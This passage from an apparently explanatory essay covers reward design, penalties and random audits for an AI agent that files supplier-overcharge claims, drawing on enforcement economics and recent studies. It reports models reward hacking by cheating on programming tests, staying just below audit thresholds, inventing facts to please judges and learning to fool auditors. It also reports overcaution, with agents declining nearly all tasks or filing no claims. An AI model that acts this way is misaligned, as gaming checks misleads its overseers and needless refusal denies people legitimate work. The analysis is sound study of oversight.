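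The $5,250 follows from the rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Here the reward has to cancel a $1,000 credit and impose a $1,500 loss, and dividing that $2,500 by the 0.4 probability of detection gives $6,250. The agent loses $1,000 of this when the chain withdraws the credit, the equivalent of a fee refund, and the remaining $5,250 is the reversal penalty.

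This calculation assumes that all suppliers are equally likely to contest a wrong claim. Suppose instead that half of each group comes from small suppliers, who contest 10 percent of wrong claims, and half from large ones, who contest 70 percent. The average contest rate is still 40 percent, but a wrong claim against a small supplier earns the agent $375 on average. The agent would claim on all 500 invoices from small suppliers and only 20 from large ones.

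Real suppliers hesitate to complain. In a survey reported in Food Manufacture's *Suppliers still hesitant to report retail issues, despite ‘no retaliation’ promise* (2025), 36 percent of suppliers were unsure about taking a problem to the Adjudicator and 6 percent were unwilling. The main reason was fear that the retailer would find out.

### Random audits

The chain can reach the uncontested errors by having an independent reviewer check a random share of the claims. If the reviewer catches every wrong claim they see, the necessary charge falls as audits become more common:

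| Share of claims audited | Chance of catching a wrong claim | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | $5,250 |
| 10% | 46% | $4,435 |
| 20% | 52% | $3,808 |
| 50% | 70% | $2,571 |
| 100% | 100% | $1,500 |

When 20 percent of claims are audited and the charge is $3,808, a wrong claim against a small supplier loses the agent about $346 on average instead of earning it $375. The audits also return money to some suppliers who would never have complained.

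Frequent audits with small fines probably train a model better than rare audits with large ones, even if the average fine is the same. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to please an automated judge that predicts which answers people prefer. In some runs, they audited a random share of answers with better judges and fined the model for scores that those judges didn't support. When they audited less often, they raised the fine so that the audit rate times the fine stayed the same. With 2 percent of answers audited, evaluators preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67.2 percent of the time, hardly more than the 66.6 percent without audits. With 20 percent audited, the figure was 71.4 percent. Part of the reason is that a rare, very large fine can dominate a training update.

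Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, got worse results from random audits. They started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and checked about a third of the answers that passed. At the end of training, 46 to 56 percent of its answers were still cheats.

Their penalty was probably too small for that audit rate. An uncaught cheat scored 3.5 points, a caught one −2.5 and an honest failure 0.5. With a third of them caught, cheats averaged about 1.5 points, three times as much as honest failures. Li and colleagues had much more success when they prioritized auditing problems on which few of the model's attempts had passed, because training reinforces an uncaught cheat most strongly on those problems. Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps, with about half as many audits.

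That method depended on scoring a caught cheat lower than an honest failure. When the researchers scored the two the same, which is roughly what a fee refund does, targeting those problems worked no better than choosing problems at random.

On a number puzzle, they also tried increasing the charge to make up for undetected cheating, using the same calculation that produces the $5,250. This reduced cheating, but the model was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on new problems than with the targeted audits. Rescaling rewards within each group of attempts can also weaken a large charge, as Che and colleagues found for penalties on wrong answers. A developer should check how the training method treats the $5,250 before relying on it.

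The two studies have conflicting findings on targeted audits. Wang and colleagues found that random audits were about as efficient per audit as targeted ones. They also found preliminary, statistically uncertain evidence that the model learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit. The chain could use both kinds, but it needs some random audits because only those give an unbiased estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

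### Other ways to repair the reward

**Delayed credit.** The chain should wait for disputes to end before crediting a claim, since otherwise the metric would be $1 million. But waiting removes only the $380,000 that suppliers win back and leaves the $570,000 they never contest. *RLHS* (2025) supports delay by arguing theoretically that training on feedback from people who know the outcome generally reduces misalignment. Medicare's delay in paying its auditors had no visible effect on what they collected.

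**Credit for money owed to suppliers.** If some suppliers billed too little, crediting the agent for reporting it gives the agent a reason to look for those errors. It doesn't reduce the reward for a wrong claim. Medicare also pays its auditors for finding underpayments, but they still report mostly overpayments.

The people who settle disputes also need balanced incentives. The Adjudicator found that some supermarkets charged suppliers' successful counterclaims to their buying teams' budgets but didn't credit those budgets with money from the supermarkets' own claims. Buyers therefore had a reason to resist paying suppliers back.

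**Caps on volume.** A cap is crude but easy to apply, and it works even if the reward is wrong. If the chain allows 100 claims, an agent paid on money kept will choose the first two groups. Wrong claims fall from 950 to 52, and the chain misses only two overcharges. The cap works less well if the agent knows which suppliers dispute claims. It would then choose a correct invoice from a small supplier, worth $900 on average, over a large supplier's invoice that has a 20 percent chance of being an overcharge but is worth $440.

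Most large British supermarkets agreed to claim no further back than the two previous financial years, although the law allowed six. Before that, in 2014, the regulator, the Groceries Code Adjudicator, received more complaints about no-win, no-fee invoice auditors than about anything else, according to Food Manufacture's *Suppliers complain of ‘forensic’ investigations by retailers* (2014). The share of suppliers reporting problems with these audits fell from 45 percent in 2014 to 5 percent in 2020, according to the Adjudicator's *Forensic auditing*. Other changes may have contributed, and the Adjudicator was still hearing of thousands of claims a year in 2021.

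The best evidence for using an independent judge comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29 percent of these audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit, despite severe penalties on paper.

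For half of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and rechecked 20 percent of their readings. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

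Paying the judge for each error found would give it less reason to check as the agent improves. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that stronger penalties can weaken an auditor's reason to look, because a better-behaved agent leaves less to find. If a check costs the judge $50 and each error found pays $400, checking claims that are wrong 10 percent of the time loses $10 per check on average. The judge stops checking, and the agent can go back to overclaiming. A flat fee and a fixed number of audits avoid this.

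The judge must also be able to detect the harm, which the quality measures in the Pakistani tax trial mostly couldn't. The automated judges that Wang and colleagues trained couldn't verify facts. Models trained to get high scores from one of these judges invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests.

When the researchers used a judge to pick the best of 64 answers, better judges didn't confirm 42 percent of the apparent improvement. Giving the original judge 16 times as much training data cut that share to 17 percent. Using a judge from a different model family made little difference.

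**Credit for prevention.** Suppose 30 of the 50 overcharges come from one outdated price list. Correcting the list would save the chain $30,000 per batch but leave the agent less to recover. Like a tax farmer on a short lease, an agent scored on one batch at a time has little stake in later batches.

The chain could reward the agent for reducing the overcharge rate. Shi's finding that deterrence produced most of the savings from Medicare's audits suggests that this could be valuable. But a reduction would be hard to measure. With random samples of 200 invoices before and after, a fall from 5 to 2 percent would not quite be statistically significant. The reward should also depend on the measured overcharge rate, not on how many invoices the agent blocks, or it would repeat the flaw in Medicare's payments for averted spending.

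### An agent that claims nothing

Heavy charges can also stop the agent from making valid claims. At a charge of $5,250, even the first group loses points on average if reviewers mistakenly reverse more than about 13 percent of valid claims, so the agent does best by claiming nothing. Auditing 20 percent of claims with a $3,808 charge raises that limit to about 17 percent, which is another reason to prefer frequent audits.

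Training can teach an agent to stop filing claims even when the reviewers make no mistakes. An agent that starts by claiming on every invoice loses an average of $1,375 per invoice under the corrected reward. It can raise its score to zero by filing fewer claims of every kind until it files none. Something similar happened to the small models that Che and colleagues penalized for wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues saw a programming model decline almost every task when they rewarded it for declining.

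A controller that changed the rewards during training, based on how well the results matched the designer's priorities, worked better. Wrong answers fell from 62 to 29 percent of the total, while under fixed rewards they stayed around 60 percent. On new programming tasks, the model gave fewer wrong answers than one trained on a fixed reward (57 percent compared with 84), but it solved fewer tasks because it declined more often. These figures come from one training run per method.

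The confidence report that Che and colleagues prefer is a simpler remedy. The agent learns to report the probability that each invoice is an overcharge, and ordinary software files a claim whenever that probability is above 60 percent.

This works only if the training labels are right. If the chain labels every uncontested claim as valid, 60 percent of wrong claims will be labeled valid. For the 900 invoices in the last group, the agent would learn to report about 60.1 percent, and the software would claim on every one. The labels should therefore come from random audits that include invoices on which nobody filed a claim.

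### Where the analogy fails

Economists developed most of this theory for people and firms. A small audit firm might be unable to pay $5,250 when a $1,000 claim is reversed, or might refuse a contract that required it. Polinsky and Shavell explain that an offender's wealth limits the fine, and that a lower fine can be better because people dislike risk. An AI agent has no wealth to limit the charge, and nobody has to persuade it to take the job, so the developer can choose any charge that works in training.

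The agent may still act as if its losses were limited. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to leave. Penalizing the harmful outcome has no effect, because the assistant disregards anything that happens after the interaction ends. Something similar could happen if a developer never let the score for a batch fall below zero. Once a few early reversals had brought the score to zero, further reversals could not lower it, so the agent would have a reason to claim on every remaining invoice.

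Unlike the agent, the company that supplies it has wealth and can turn down a contract. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that treating AI agents as money-maximizers partly conflates them with their providers. If the chain corrects the agent's reward but pays the provider a share of recoveries, the provider still has a reason to tune the agent to overclaim. Correcting only the provider's contract isn't enough either. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. Fining the provider won't change the agent's next claim unless someone retrains or reconfigures the agent.

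Unlike a person, software can also file all 1,000 claims for almost nothing, so the reward has to discourage the weak claims that labor costs used to discourage.

Training against an auditor may also teach the agent to fool the auditor. Li and colleagues assume that their strict check is reliable and that its errors don't depend on what the model does. An agent that learns to write persuasive claims would break that assumption. If it halved the auditor's chance of spotting an error, auditing 20 percent of claims would catch no more errors than auditing 10 percent does now, and the charge would have to rise from $3,808 to $4,435. The chain might not notice, because the audit results would seem to be improving.

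People do this too. The auditors in Gujarat reported unusually many readings just below the legal limit. But an AI agent can practice against the same auditor thousands of times during training. The chain should therefore keep some audits, ideally by different reviewers, out of the reward.

### What to measure after deployment

The table compares three agents that the chain might deploy, using the original assumption that every supplier contests 40 percent of wrong claims:

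| Measurement | Claims on the first group | Claims on everything | Claims on nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money kept | $38,400 | $620,000 | $0 |
| Claims that are valid | 90% | 5% | No claims |
| Claims that suppliers reverse | 4% | 38% | No claims |
| Contested claims that suppliers win | 100% | 100% | No claims |
| Overcharges among invoices left alone | 14 of 960 | None left | 50 of 1,000 |

The overturn rate is 100 percent for both agents that file claims, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The share of all claims that suppliers reverse is more useful, but it would stay low if an agent targeted suppliers who rarely complain. The chain should therefore review a random sample of claims and report accuracy separately for small and large suppliers.

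It should also compare recoveries with an independent estimate of what suppliers owe. A reviewer who checked 200 random invoices would find about 10 overcharges, which implies that suppliers owe $50,000 in total, with a margin of error of about $30,000. This estimate is too imprecise to use for rewarding prevention, but recoveries of $620,000 would be far above that range. Continued checks on invoices the agent left alone would show whether it had become too reluctant to make claims.

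The agent may also be exploiting the checks if its claims cluster just below an amount or risk score that triggers a review, or if it passes audits used in training more often than audits kept out of training.

None of these measurements fully captures the harm claims do to suppliers, so the chain should also survey suppliers anonymously. In the Groceries Code Adjudicator's *High Code compliance maintained as some supplier issues increase* (2026), 20 percent of suppliers reported problems with how promptly retailers resolve invoice discrepancies. If a supplier waited months for its money after a wrong claim, the agent's score would be the same as if the chain had repaid it the next day.
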